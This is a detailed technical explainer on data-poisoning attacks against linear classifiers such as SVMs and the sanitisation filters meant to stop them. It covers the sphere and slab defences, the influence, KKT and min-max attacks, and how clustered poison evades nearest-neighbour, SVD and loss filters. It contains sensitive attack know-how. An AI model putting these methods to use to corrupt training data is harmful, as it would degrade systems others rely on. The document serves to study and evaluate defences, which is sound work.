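If an attack contains two positive points that both have some hinge loss under the current model, the attacker can replace them with their weighted average, carrying their combined weight. The class mean stays the same, so the filter doesn't change. The average loss also stays the same, because the hinge loss is a linear function of position wherever it is above zero. The filter accepts the merged point because, for given centres, the sphere and slab are convex, so any point between two accepted points is also accepted. Repeating this leaves a single positive point with a loss. The attacker can merge the positive points without a loss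 in the same way, and then do the same for the negative class. The attacker therefore never needs more than four locations, one with a loss and one without in each class.

The next step removes the dependence on the number of features. With the four weights held fixed, each estimated centre is a fixed mixture of the clean centre and the attack points. The sphere and slab rules then depend on the attack points' locations only through inner products such as ⟨x, x⟩ and ⟨x, μ₊⟩, and the hinge loss depends on them only through ⟨θ, x⟩. These products involve the four attack points, the two clean centres and the model parameters θ. The inner products of these seven vectors form a symmetric 7×7 matrix with 28 distinct entries, and the 6 that involve only the clean centres and θ are already known.

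Steinhardt and colleagues solve for the remaining 22 entries instead of the coordinates. The matrix is 7×7 whether the data have 784 features or 2,048. Solving for its entries also avoids the curved boundary in the example, because the slab rule is linear in those entries, although it is quadratic in the coordinates of the poison, which caused the hole. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, so that its entries are the inner products of some set of vectors. Maximising a linear function under linear constraints and this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. An appendix gives a formula for turning the solved matrix back into four points.

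The formula for the estimated centre in that appendix omits ε, which should multiply the attack weights. Those weights add up to 1, so the printed formula would give the poison as much influence as all the clean data combined.

A matrix of inner products contains lengths and angles but not individual pixel values, so the program can't require each pixel to lie between 0 and 1. This is consistent with the image experiments, which ignore pixel limits. The attack points the program finds may not correspond to any image that someone could submit.

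### Does random sampling still give an upper bound?

The semidefinite program finds the worst locations for one fixed choice of the four weights. The weights also affect the centres, and letting them vary makes the problem non-convex again. The weights add up to 1, so only three are free. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore draw them at random many times, solve the program for each draw, and keep the highest loss.

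The result is not strictly an upper bound. Ũ(θ) requires the highest loss over all possible weights, but the highest loss in a random sample of weights may be lower than that. If the sample misses the weights that give the highest loss, the computed value is too low, and a real attack could in principle exceed it. A fixed filter doesn't have this problem, because its worst point is the solution of a single convex problem.

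The possible size of the shortfall depends on the number of draws, which the paper gives only as "sufficiently large", and on how the loss varies with the weights. The shortfall may be a concern because the strongest attack the paper describes puts almost all of its weight on one location. If the draws are uniform, only about one in 2,000 puts at least 95% of the weight on a single point, and about one in 250 puts at least 90% there. More draws would reduce the shortfall. One could get a strict bound by computing the loss on a grid of weights and proving a limit on how much it can rise between neighbouring grid points.

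At small poison fractions the error is probably modest, because the weights have little effect on the centres. A draw with 90% of the weight on the best point would then capture roughly 90% of its loss. The error could be larger at ε = 30%, where the weights matter more. But the finding that the filter fails at 30% depends on a measured attack rather than on the bound, so the sampling problem mainly affects the claim that the filter is safe at low poison fractions.

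### Results on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish

For poison fractions up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues report a maximum training loss of 0.12 on MNIST-1-7 and consider the dataset safe. Taken as a bound, 0.12 would limit the error on clean training points to 12%. That is a weak guarantee for a dataset on which an SVM normally makes fewer than 1% errors, and it is already higher than the limit of 7% that the oracle filter achieves on MNIST-1-7 with six times as much poison. Even so, it excludes the kind of collapse that the same filter suffers at 30%:

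| Dataset, ε = 30% | Test hinge loss before attack | Test hinge loss after attack | Test error before attack | Test error after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1% | 22% |

Random guessing gives an error of 50% on two classes of roughly equal size, so the MNIST-1-7 classifier had lost most of its usefulness. The two datasets end up with similar hinge losses but quite different error rates, presumably because more of the loss on Dogfish comes from points that the model still classifies correctly but with too little margin.

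The attack on MNIST-1-7 works much like the two-dimensional example. Almost all of the poison sits at one location, far on the other side of the opposite class's centre and well outside the feasible set of the clean filter. It shifts the estimated centre of its own class and rotates the slab until the poison falls inside it. The sphere remains in place but, as Steinhardt and colleagues note, does not stop the attack by itself. Koh and colleagues later explained the 2017 attack the same way, saying that it moves the centres and so disables the slab, which raises test error by 39 percentage points. They add that the centres barely move when the poison fraction is low.

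The 40% error is consistent with the certified limit of 7% for the same dataset and poison fraction, because that limit applies to poison that passes a filter with the true centres. Such a filter would have removed these points before training. The attack shows that the 7% limit does not carry over to a filter that a defender could actually build from the pooled data. Both cases use the same classifier, clean images and amount of poison, so the dataset is unlikely to explain the failure. The exact figure calls for some caution, since a real attacker who must submit images with valid pixel values has fewer places to put the poison and might cause less than 40% error.

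### Thresholds that stay fixed

The 2017 paper doesn't fully explain how the constant thresholds r and s were chosen, and one referee complained that both the method and the values used were unclear. For the plots of the oracle filter, the authors set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data. A defender who has only the pooled data can't compute that percentile either, so choosing a threshold this way would also require information that only an oracle has.

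In practice a defender would probably set the thresholds from the pool, as Koh and colleagues did when they had each filter remove 5% of each class. The attacker can then influence the thresholds too. In the example at ε = 30%, the estimated positive centre has moved by 1.5, so clean points on the far side of the class are up to 1.5 further from it. A radius based on a percentile of the distances may well grow as a result. If it grew from 2.5 to 3, the poison's furthest reach would increase from 3.8 to 4.8.

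A fixed percentage also limits how much poison the filter can remove. When 37.5% of a class is poisoned, a filter that deletes 5% of the class removes at most about 13% of the poison, even if every deleted point is poisoned. At ε = 3%, with all the poison in one class, the same filter could remove up to 88%. A filter with constant thresholds can delete every poisoned point that falls outside them. The reported bound of 0.12 applies to constant thresholds and may not hold for a defender who recomputes them from the pool.

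### Clean points that the shifted filter deletes

When the filter moves towards the poison, it also moves away from some of the clean data, so the attacker gets clean points removed from the training set as well as poison admitted. In the example at ε = 30%, a clean positive point at (1, 1) lies at distance 1 from its true centre and passes the clean filter. The rotated slab gives it a product of 1.07 and rejects it. A clean point at (1, −2) is 2.85 from the estimated centre, so it falls outside the sphere.

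The 2017 analysis ignores the harm done when the filter deletes clean points. This omission is fairly minor for an oracle filter, because the defender can choose thresholds that keep nearly all the clean points, and the attacker can't control which ones the filter deletes. With estimated centres, the attacker has some control. Poison might, for instance, shift the centres so that the filter deletes the clean points that hold the decision boundary in place. The resulting damage could exceed the computed bound even if the maximisation over weights were exact. Koh and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't consider clean points that an attacker gets the filter to delete.

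## Attacks with 3% poison that leave the sphere and slab almost unmoved

The attack that rotated the slab on MNIST-1-7 needed 30% poison. Koh and colleagues thought that real attackers might control only a small fraction of the training data, so in 2018 they limited the attacker to 3%. With 3% poison, the centres hardly move. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the positive centre could shift by at most 0.15, compared with 1.5 at 30%. The attacker can still do a lot of damage on some datasets by using points that the sphere and slab would accept even if their centres were computed from clean data.

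As before, the defender fits a filter on the pooled data and deletes 5% of each class. The attacker doesn't know whether the defender will use the sphere, the slab or one of three other filters, which the next section covers. Koh and colleagues tested each attack against each filter separately and scored it by the lowest of the five test errors, so one effective filter was enough to make an attack fail. The attacker made the poison pass both the sphere and the slab, although no defender in these tests used both.

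### Choosing poison that the filter accepts

Let P be the set of poisoned points, β the parameters of the filter (for the sphere and slab, the class centres) and F(β) its feasible set. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise the test loss of θ̂ over all choices of P, where

- P contains εn points, all inside F(β)
- β comes from the clean data and P together
- θ̂ is the model with the lowest regularised training loss on the clean data and P together

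The objective is the test loss, whereas the 2017 bound used the pooled training loss. The problem is still simplified, because it assumes that the filter deletes no clean points and it uses the hinge loss in place of the number of errors.

The problem is hard for two reasons. The test loss depends on P only through θ̂, the result of training a model, so each candidate attack requires a new round of training. The feasible set also depends on P, so Koh and colleagues alternate between the poison and the filter. They fit the filter on the clean data, find effective poison against that filter, refit the filter with the poison included, and repeat the last two steps. This makes progress as long as the poison remains feasible after each refit, which is likely when the centres barely move.

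The attacker can also fit the filter once, on the clean data, and plan the whole attack against it without refitting. Below, "frozen" refers to such a run and "refitted" to one where the attacker updates the filter. The terms describe only the attacker's planning, since the defender fits the real filter on the pooled data in both cases.

Word counts in text data must be whole numbers. Like the 2017 attack on IMDB, all three attacks find fractional counts and round them at random, which can push a document outside the sphere. The 2018 method allows for this by limiting the expected squared distance from the centre after rounding. The expected square of a rounded count is a piecewise-linear function of the fractional count, matching the true square at each whole number, so a linear program can handle the constraint. The solutions also tend to be nearly whole numbers, so rounding changes them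 less.

### The influence attack

The first solver moves the poisoned points uphill on the test loss. It needs to know how the test loss changes when a poisoned point x̃ moves slightly, and a formula based on influence functions gives an estimate:

gradient with respect to x̃ = −gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ / ∂θ ∂x̃)

The last factor describes how the point's pull on the weights changes as the point moves. The inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts that change in pull into a change in the trained weights. The vector g, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, converts the change in weights into a change in test loss.

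The attack starts from randomly chosen clean points with flipped labels. Each iteration trains the model, moves the poison a step in the direction of the gradient, and then projects any point that has left the feasible set onto the nearest point inside it. In a refitted run, the attacker also updates the filter after each iteration. The hinge loss has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, which makes the gradient a poor guide, so Koh and colleagues compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the loss.

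Earlier gradient attacks moved every poisoned point separately. The 2018 version moves only two locations, one per class, and puts many copies at each. A theorem in the next section shows that two locations are enough against a fixed convex feasible set. An older-style attack that used projection, but not the smoothing, the concentration on two locations or the improved rounding, could not push the test error on Enron above 10%.

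In the influence attack, the step involving H⁻¹ takes a lot of computation, as does the projection when there are many features, and IMDB was too large for the method. The attack can also get stuck at a local maximum.

### The KKT attack and its decoy models

With the second solver, the attacker avoids repeated training by choosing in advance which bad model the defender should end up with. Koh and colleagues call this model's weights decoy parameters. The solver then searches for poison that makes the decoy the best model for the pooled data.

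A model minimises a convex training loss when the gradients of all the terms cancel. This is a case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum, which give the attack its name. Under the hinge loss, a positive point x with a margin below 1 contributes a gradient of −x, and a negative one contributes +x. If the attacker puts a fraction ε₊ of positive poison at x₊ and a fraction ε₋ of negative poison at x₋, the condition becomes

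g_c − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ_decoy = 0

where g_c is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy. The solver looks for the two feasible locations that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible, with the margin of each at most 1. For a given split between ε₊ and ε₋ this is a convex problem. The experiments tried seven splits, from all positive to all negative.

The condition also shows that a small amount of poison can have a large effect when the feasible set is large. The combined pull of the poison is at most ε times the length of the longest feasible point. At ε = 3%, points of length 3 can have a combined pull of at most 0.09, whereas points of length 30 can reach 0.9.

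A useful decoy has a high test loss but still fits the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise 3% poison could not make it the best model. To find one, the attacker trains a model on clean data and picks the test points where its loss is high. The attacker then flips their labels, adds several copies of each to the clean training set, and trains the decoy on the combined data.

Flipping the points that the clean model already handles badly keeps the cost low. A test point with a margin of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5 under the clean model, but after its label is flipped the margin is 0.5 and the loss is only 0.5. Roughly speaking, the decoy's average loss on the clean training data exceeds that of the clean model by at most

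(number of flipped points / number of clean points) × (average loss of the clean model on the flipped points)

With 200 flipped points, 4,000 clean ones and an average flipped loss of 0.5, the excess is at most 0.025. (The description of the experiments says that the attacker chose points with a high loss after flipping, which conflicts with the algorithm and with this argument.)

The attacker varies the loss threshold and the number of copies to produce many candidate decoys. On Enron this gave 99 candidates, and 48 remained after removing any for which another candidate had both higher test error and lower training loss. On IMDB, 18 remained. The attacker builds an attack for each remaining decoy and keeps the most damaging one. The trained model need not reach the decoy exactly, and an attack that fell short of a decoy with high test error sometimes did more damage than one that exactly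 reached a decoy with lower test error.

### The min-max attack

The third solver starts from Algorithm 1 of the 2017 paper, which repeatedly finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model and updates the weights in response. This attack is designed to raise the pooled loss on the clean and poisoned data. When the poison fraction is low, it can do so with poison that the model fails to fit, and the clean loss and test error may both stay low.

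Koh and colleagues fixed this by adding a decoy. In every round, the attack chooses the point with the highest loss under the current model among feasible points whose loss under the decoy is at most 0.25. Training on these points moves the weights towards the decoy, because that lowers their loss. The attack also discards the points chosen in the early rounds, before the weights have settled. The decoy limit also keeps the poison's final loss low, which helps it get past filters that delete points with a high training loss.

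The min-max solver chooses the label of each poisoned point during optimization, so the attacker doesn't have to try different splits between the classes. This makes it practical for problems with more than two classes. On the full ten-digit MNIST dataset, 3% poison raised the test error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the most effective filter tested. But the min-max solver uses training loss as a stand-in for test loss, so it is suited only to indiscriminate attacks, while the other two solvers can also target a chosen set of test points.

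### Results on the two text datasets

These are the results for 3% poison. Without poison, the test error was 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB.

| Attack (frozen runs) | Enron test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | IMDB test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

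The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The 28 minutes for min-max covers only its first decoy, which already gave 23.0% error. The random rounding adds noise, so small differences between the error rates mean little.

Every error rate in the table comes from a frozen run, which matters when comparing them with the headline figures. Koh and colleagues report 21% in the text and 23% in a figure caption for a refitted influence attack on Enron, without explaining the difference. The 24% in the abstract covers all three attacks and matches the frozen min-max result of 23.7%. Under the same conditions, the KKT attack was about four points ahead of the influence attack, but the two would look about equal if the frozen KKT result were compared with the refitted influence result.

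Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the defender's training procedure. On Enron, the attacker assumed λ = 0.09 while the defender's actual λ varied from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the sphere filter at the lowest λ, the error from the influence attack fell below 10%, but min-max still caused 22% error. Stronger regularisation generally made the damage worse, because a more constrained model has more trouble fitting both the clean points and the poison. This suggests that the attacks don't depend on overfitting. They also remained effective against the sphere and slab when the defender switched to the logistic loss or made only one pass over the data.

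Knowing the test set may help an attacker more on small datasets. Suya and colleagues found that the best attacks on an undefended Dogfish classifier raised the test error to 31.8% but the error on clean training data to only 6.5%. They attributed the gap to attacks that fit the particular test set, so they averaged over both sets when reporting Dogfish results. They found no such problem on Enron or MNIST-1-7.

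### How much of the damage comes from moving the filter?

Comparing the frozen and refitted runs gives a rough estimate of how much damage comes from the filter's movement. In a frozen run, the attacker picks points inside the filter fitted on clean data. A defender who kept that filter would accept all but the few points that rounding pushes out, so the damage comes from the filter's loose shape. Any extra damage in the refitted run comes from letting the attacker take advantage of the filter's movement.

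| Rise in test error, in percentage points | Enron, ε = 3% | MNIST-1-7, ε = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence attack, frozen | 15.4 | 1.1 |
| Influence attack, refitted | 18 to 20 | 7.5 |
| Semidefinite attack of 2017 | none reported | 39 |

On Enron, refitting adds between 3 and 5 points, depending on whether the figure in the text or the caption is correct. So about four fifths of the damage comes from the loose shape of the filter and about one fifth from moving it. On MNIST-1-7, at ten times the poison fraction, most of the damage comes from moving the filter. An attacker who ignores this movement achieves only 1.1 of the 7.5 points, or 15%. That share drops to 3% if we use the semidefinite attack to measure how much damage was possible.

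The gap between 7.5 and 39 shows that the refitted influence attack is far from the worst case at ε = 30%. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the step size or starting points badly, or that alternating between updating the poison and refitting the filter may work poorly at high poison fractions. The second explanation seems plausible. The gradient measures how a poisoned point affects the trained model with the filter held fixed, so it omits any benefit from shifting a centre. The influence attack therefore moves the filter only as a side effect, whereas the semidefinite program includes the movement in its optimisation. The test conditions also differed, since the 2017 attack did not enforce the limits on pixel values and was tested against thresholds that did not depend on the pool.

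A planned shift probably could not add much more than 5 points to the test error on Enron at ε = 3%. According to Koh and colleagues, refitting mainly helps the attacker by rotating the slab, while the sphere is harder to disturb. Rotating the slab should therefore gain the attacker at most about as much as removing it would, which on Enron is only a few points. That estimate comes from the influence attack, and a better solver might make more use of the room left by removing the slab.

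The two columns of the table differ in both dataset and poison fraction, so we can't separate their effects on the reversal. But the influence attack, even when refitted, had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 3%. In that setting, the attacker could neither move the filter enough to matter nor find harmful points inside it. This agrees with the 2017 bounds, which allowed only limited damage there.

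The only runs on IMDB are frozen ones, in which poison planned entirely against a clean filter raised the test error by up to 17.3 points. The 2017 attack on IMDB also succeeded against an oracle filter at this poison fraction. Knowing the true centres would therefore do little to protect either text dataset from these attacks, because the region around those centres already contains points that are harmful enough.

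### Why some datasets resist

Koh and colleagues suspected the same causes as the 2017 paper, high dimension and poorly separated classes, but left the question open. Suya and colleagues later compared the influence, KKT and min-max attacks with a fourth method on undefended classifiers. Results varied widely between datasets but little between attacks on the same dataset, which suggests that the dataset matters more than the choice of attack.

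The fourth method, from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), also aims for a chosen bad model. The trained model provably converges to the target as the number of poisoned points grows, and another theorem gives a minimum number of points needed to reach it. With the same amount of poison, this method got closer to its target than the KKT attack did, but the two did similar damage in indiscriminate attacks.

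Clean error is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. Suya and colleagues cut the clean error on Enron to 0.2% by removing the 3% of data points nearest the decision boundary, but 3% poison still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points. On the Adult dataset, which had a clean error of 21.5%, the same fraction of poison raised it by only 3.2 percentage points. The two ratios introduced earlier, class distance to region size and class distance to spread, better predicted which datasets were more vulnerable.

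To look for a causal link, the researchers also changed MNIST-1-7 itself. They first let poisoned pixels take values from 0 up to some limit c, instead of from 0 to 1. The clean images stayed the same, and so did the separation between the classes relative to their spread. Only the attacker's region grew:

| Highest allowed pixel value (c) | Class distance / region size | Rise in test error (points) |
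| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

Images with such pixels could not exist, but the experiment isolates the effect of region size well. In another test, Suya and colleagues replaced easy digits with copies of digits near the boundary. The ratio of class distance to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and poisoning raised error by 8.1 points instead of 2.4. This is harder to interpret because the ratio of class distance to region size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12. They regard both tests as preliminary and don't claim to have proved a cause.

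The same account helps to explain when the sphere and slab are useful. Adding them cut the rise in error from 8.7 to 4.3 points on Dogfish at ε = 3%, and from 7.7 to 1.0 on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 10%. The benefit was much smaller on Enron, where the classes overlap more. A defender could try to separate the classes further with better features. When Suya and colleagues classified photographs of trucks and ships using features from a neural network, the linear classifier became more resistant to poisoning the longer the network had trained.

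The number of features may itself matter. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) argues that in a high-dimensional space, the gradients of honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so each one provides little information about the right model, while an attacker can align all the poisoned gradients. By this reasoning, a poisoned point can have about √D times as much influence as an honest one in a model with D parameters. Hoang proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker can make any chosen model a stationary point, where training would stop, if D is at least 169H²/P² for H honest and P poisoned examples.

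That theorem supports the guess about dimension but does not cover the 2018 experiments. At 3% poison it requires about 188,000 parameters, more than twice as many as an IMDB model has, and, at that size, about 14 billion honest examples. It also assumes that honest features have no preferred direction, and that the defender averages gradients in a way that limits outliers instead of deleting points. In regression, where the model predicts a number, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) finds that noise and uncertainty about predictions are pivotal to the success of attacks designed to evade several kinds of defence. This is broadly consistent with the role of spread within the classes.

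None of this work establishes how much damage the best possible attack would do. Suya and colleagues computed approximate upper limits of 20.1% error for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish at ε = 3% without a filter, but the best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7%. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that the KKT attack picks a decoy model first and then approximately enforces it, so it doesn't search over every model the defender might learn. They reformulated the full problem for logistic regression without a filter and obtained much tighter limits than a standard formulation did in the same time, but still found it difficult to certify that an attack was the best possible. The 2018 error rates on Enron and IMDB are therefore best read as lower limits on the error that 3% poison can cause.

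## Clustered poison against nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters

The 2018 attacks also had to get past three filters that don't use class centres. Sanitisation relies on harmful poison differing from the rest of the training data, but when the defender fits the filter on the pooled data, the rest includes the attacker's other points. The attacker can therefore make each poisoned point look ordinary by putting many of them in the same place, even if the whole group is far from any clean data. Koh and colleagues call this a concentrated attack.

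### What the three filters measure

Each filter gives every point an anomaly score, and the defender deletes the 5% of each class with the highest scores. The scores are:

- Nearest-neighbour filter: the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the pooled data
- SVD filter: the distance from x to a low-dimensional subspace fitted to the pooled data
- Loss filter: the loss at (x, y) of a preliminary model trained on the whole pool

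Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which a dataset has the largest total squared length. The SVD filter keeps as few of these directions as it can while leaving out less than 5% of the total. It relies on the assumption that clean data lie close to the resulting subspace and that poison lies farther from it.

For the loss filter, the defender trains a model on all the data, deletes the points it fits worst, and retrains on the rest. With a linear model, this is similar to the slab filter, since both score a point by its position along a single direction. The slab filter uses the line joining the class centres, while the loss filter learns its direction from the data.

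The nearest-neighbour and SVD scores depend only on x. If an attacker resubmits a clean email with the wrong label, the copy gets almost the same score as the original. The label affects filtering only because the defender sets a separate threshold for each class.

### Six identical points

Suppose a filter scores each point by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, and an attacker adds six identical points far from everything else. Each copy has five others at distance zero, so its score is zero, the lowest possible. With only five copies, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each would be a distant clean point, and its score would be very high.

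At a poison fraction of 3%, the attacker can add 124 points to Enron, enough for twenty such clusters. The defender still deletes 5% of the pool, about 213 points, and if all the poison scores zero, all of the deleted points are clean emails. A cluster's position doesn't affect its score, so this filter alone would put almost no limit on where the attacker could place the poison.

The defender could measure the distance to a more distant neighbour. If 124 poisoned points sit together, each has 123 poisoned neighbours, so its 124th-nearest neighbour is a clean point and the cluster stands out again. But the defender would need to know roughly how much poison to expect, and the filter would also penalise clean emails in natural groups smaller than the poisoned cluster. Koh and colleagues used the fifth-nearest neighbour in their experiments.

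Some defenders instead delete points whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. A cluster of poisoned points that share a label also gets past this rule, because the points are one another's nearest neighbours. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) groups this rule with other filters that assume poison lies far from clean data, and concludes that attacks can easily break them by placing poisoned points near one another.

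### A cluster that adds a direction to the subspace

The SVD filter takes more copies to defeat. Suppose 4,000 clean points have an average squared length of 100, for a total of 400,000. The subspace leaves out just under 5% of this total, or about 5 per point, so a typical clean point lies about 2.2 from the subspace. The attacker adds a point of length 20 in a direction where every clean point has a value of zero.

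A single such point adds 400 to the total, or about 0.1%, so the filter can leave out the new direction. If it does, the point lies 20 from the subspace, about nine times as far as a typical clean point. With 120 copies, the new direction holds 48,000 out of 448,000, or 10.7%. Leaving it out would break the 5% limit, so the fitted subspace has to include it, and all 120 copies score zero. In this example, 53 copies are enough to guarantee that the subspace includes the new direction.

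### A cluster that the preliminary model fits

A cluster also affects the loss filter through training. Suppose a model can fit a poisoned location only by changing its weights in a way that raises the average clean loss by 0.02. Over 4,000 clean points, that adds 80 to the total loss. If one poisoned point has a loss of 3, fitting it removes only 3, so training leaves the weights almost unchanged and the filter deletes the point. Fitting 120 copies removes 360, so training changes the weights and the poison ends up with no loss. Fitting the location lowers the total loss once it holds at least 27 copies. The filter then deletes the points that the poisoned model fits worst, which may be clean points whose loss the poison has raised.

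If fitting the same location raised the average clean loss by 0.1 instead, the total clean loss would rise by 400, more than the loss reduction from fitting even 120 copies. The poison would keep its high loss, and the filter could delete most of it. Clustering therefore defeats the loss filter only where fitting the poison lowers its total loss by more than it raises the total clean loss.

### What happened on Enron

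The results for different attacks on Enron help separate the effect of clustering from that of the decoy models in the previous section. The last column gives the test error against the most effective filter at a poison fraction of 3%.

| Attack | Clustered poison | Low loss under a decoy | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older influence attack | No | No | about 10% |
| 2018 influence attack | Yes | No | 18.3% |
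| Older min-max attack, with improved rounding | Yes | No | 10.0% |
| KKT attack | Yes | Yes | 22.6% |
| 2018 min-max attack | Yes | Yes | 23.7% |

The older influence attack kept its points inside the sphere and slab but left them scattered, and the SVD and loss filters deleted many of them. Its rounding was also worse, but when Koh and colleagues removed only the improved rounding from the 2018 attack, the error fell by only a few percentage points. It fell much further when they also stopped concentrating the poison. This is good evidence that clustering gets poison past the SVD filter, and the arithmetic with six identical points already proves the same for the nearest-neighbour filter.

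Koh and colleagues also report that their attacks would be just as effective if the defender dropped the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters and kept only the other three. This result applies to attacks designed to evade all five filters. The SVD filter can still catch a less careful attacker, as the scattered attack shows.

The evidence on the loss filter is more mixed. The older min-max attack produces fairly concentrated poison even though it isn't explicitly designed to, yet the loss filter held it to 10.0%, because at a low poison fraction its points keep a high loss. The 2018 influence attack also relied on clustering alone to get past this filter, and reached 18.3%. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this approach depends partly on luck, because the attacker can't guarantee that the poisoned points will have a low loss.

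Decoys make an attack's success depend less on luck, because the attacker can limit the poison's loss under the decoy. The min-max attack fixes this limit at 0.25, while the KKT attack sets it from the distribution of losses under the decoy. Even with a decoy, the loss filter can be the best of the five filters. On the ten-digit MNIST data, it held the min-max attack to 13.7%, compared with 15.2% for the sphere filter.

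### When the attacker guesses the training procedure wrong

The attacker's choice of decoy depends on how the defender trains. On Enron, Koh and colleagues tested a defender who switched to the logistic loss and one who made a single pass over the data, stopping short of the exact minimum. In both cases, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage, but all three attacks stayed effective against the other four filters.

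The nearest-neighbour, SVD, sphere and slab filters use only the positions of points, so they delete the same poison however the defender trains the model. The loss filter depends on the trained model, so poison designed to have a low loss may have a high one if that model differs from the one the attacker expected.

Similarly, increasing the defender's regularisation strength, λ, above the value the attacker assumed sometimes helped the loss filter catch points that had previously passed. The min-max attack, however, at first did more damage against the loss filter as λ rose. Koh and colleagues suspect that its fixed limit of 0.25 was stricter than the KKT attack's and so left it more room for error. They therefore advise attackers to set conservative limits.

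Given these results, a defender who uses the loss filter might benefit from keeping the training procedure secret from a real attacker, but secrecy gives no protection in the game set out at the start, where the attacker knows the whole procedure. An attacker unsure of the details could also plan for several possible models and accept somewhat less damage.

Attacks also do less damage when the attacker doesn't know the test set. In the journal version of the paper, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) planned attacks on Enron using the clean training data in place of the test set. This reduced the error from 23.7% to 19.0% for min-max, from 22.6% to 16.5% for KKT, and from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack.

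### Theorem 1: two locations are enough

An attacker might expect to pay for clustering, since poison spread over many locations could in principle push the model in ways that a cluster can't. Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper shows that this is not so under three conditions:

- The defender deletes every point outside a fixed feasible set.
- The feasible positions for each class form a convex set.
- The defender trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression by minimising the regularised training loss.

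Suppose a set of m feasible poisoned points leads the defender to learn the weights θ̂. Then another feasible set, with at most m points at two distinct locations, one per class, leads to the same θ̂ and therefore the same test error. The number of copies at each location may be fractional, so a real attacker has to round it.

The proof is easiest to follow for the hinge loss. The poison affects the KKT condition only through its total gradient, so any other poison with the same total gives the same model. (This assumes that the loss is a sum divided by the number of clean points, so that dropping a poisoned point doesn't change the weight of the penalty.)

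Poisoned points with a margin above 1 contribute nothing to the gradient, so the attacker can drop them. A positive point x with a margin below 1 contributes −x, so 60 such points contribute −60 times their average position. The attacker can move all 60 to that average without changing the total gradient. The average position is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and its margin is below 1 because it equals the average of the original margins. The same step works for the negative class. A point with a margin of exactly 1 can contribute any fraction of −x, which is one source of the fractional copies.

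With the logistic loss, every point contributes to the gradient, and points with lower margins contribute more. Take two positive points, x₁ and x₂, with margins of 0 and 2. Their gradients are −0.5x₁ and −0.12x₂. The attacker merges them at their average position, weighted by 0.5 and 0.12, which has a margin of about 0.38. The gradient of a point there is about −0.40 times its position, so 1.53 copies give the same total gradient as the original two points.

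In general, the merged location must pull hard enough that the attacker needs no more copies than before. Koh and colleagues prove the theorem for any loss c(−y⟨θ, x⟩) where c is convex, increasing and twice differentiable, and c″/c′ never increases. The last condition ensures that a merged point pulls at least as hard as the original points did on average. Their own proof uses Carathéodory numbers, which give the number of points in a set needed to write any weighted average of its members.

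For an SVM with k classes, the corresponding number of locations is k(k − 1), or 90 for the ten digits of MNIST. Poison equal to 3% of MNIST's 60,000 training images would still allow 20 copies at each location, well above the six needed to defeat the nearest-neighbour filter.

### Merging the points also changes the filter

Theorem 1 assumes a fixed feasible set, but the five filters in these experiments all depend on the pooled data. When the attacker merges scattered poison into two locations, the defender fits a different filter, and the merged points may not pass it. Koh and colleagues concede this but argue that concentrating the points tends to make them more acceptable to the filter, so the new attack will probably be feasible if the old one was.

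The strength of that argument depends on the filter. For the nearest-neighbour filter, six or more copies at each location are enough for it to hold. For the loss filter, the theorem guarantees that merging leaves the trained model unchanged. Only the threshold can then move, provided the defender trains the preliminary model in the same way as the final one and the filter deletes no clean points that affect the model. For the sphere and slab filters, the theorem's construction discards poisoned points with zero loss. Removing them may shift a centre, though only slightly at ε = 3%. The 2017 semidefinite program avoided this problem by keeping such points, but it used four locations instead of two.

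Merging poisoned points is least reliable against the SVD filter. In the example with 4,000 clean points, an attacker might put 60 positive points at 20 in the new direction and another 60 at −8. Together they account for 27,840 of the total squared length, or 6.5%, so the subspace has to include the direction and every poisoned point scores zero. Merging them puts all 120 at the average, 6, where they account for only 4,320, or about 1%. The subspace can then leave that direction out, in which case all the poison would lie 6 from the subspace, nearly three times as far as a typical clean point, and the filter might delete much of it.

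The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack on a data-dependent filter has an equally good version with two locations, but it still gives the attacker a sensible way to narrow the search. Koh and colleagues tested the finished attacks against filters fitted on the clean and poisoned data together, so the claim that clustered poison gets past these filters doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Deleting duplicates

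A defender could delete repeated points to counter clustering. Koh and colleagues note that the attacker can add a little random noise so that no two points are identical but the cluster stays tight, and that randomised rounding already does something like this on text data.

When each email is represented by 5,116 word counts, the noise can be very small. The attacker could make 124 copies of an email and add a different word to each. No two copies would be identical, but each pair would be only √2, or about 1.4, apart. Real emails usually differ in far more than two words, so the copies would still be unusually close neighbours. The added word would also hardly affect their loss.

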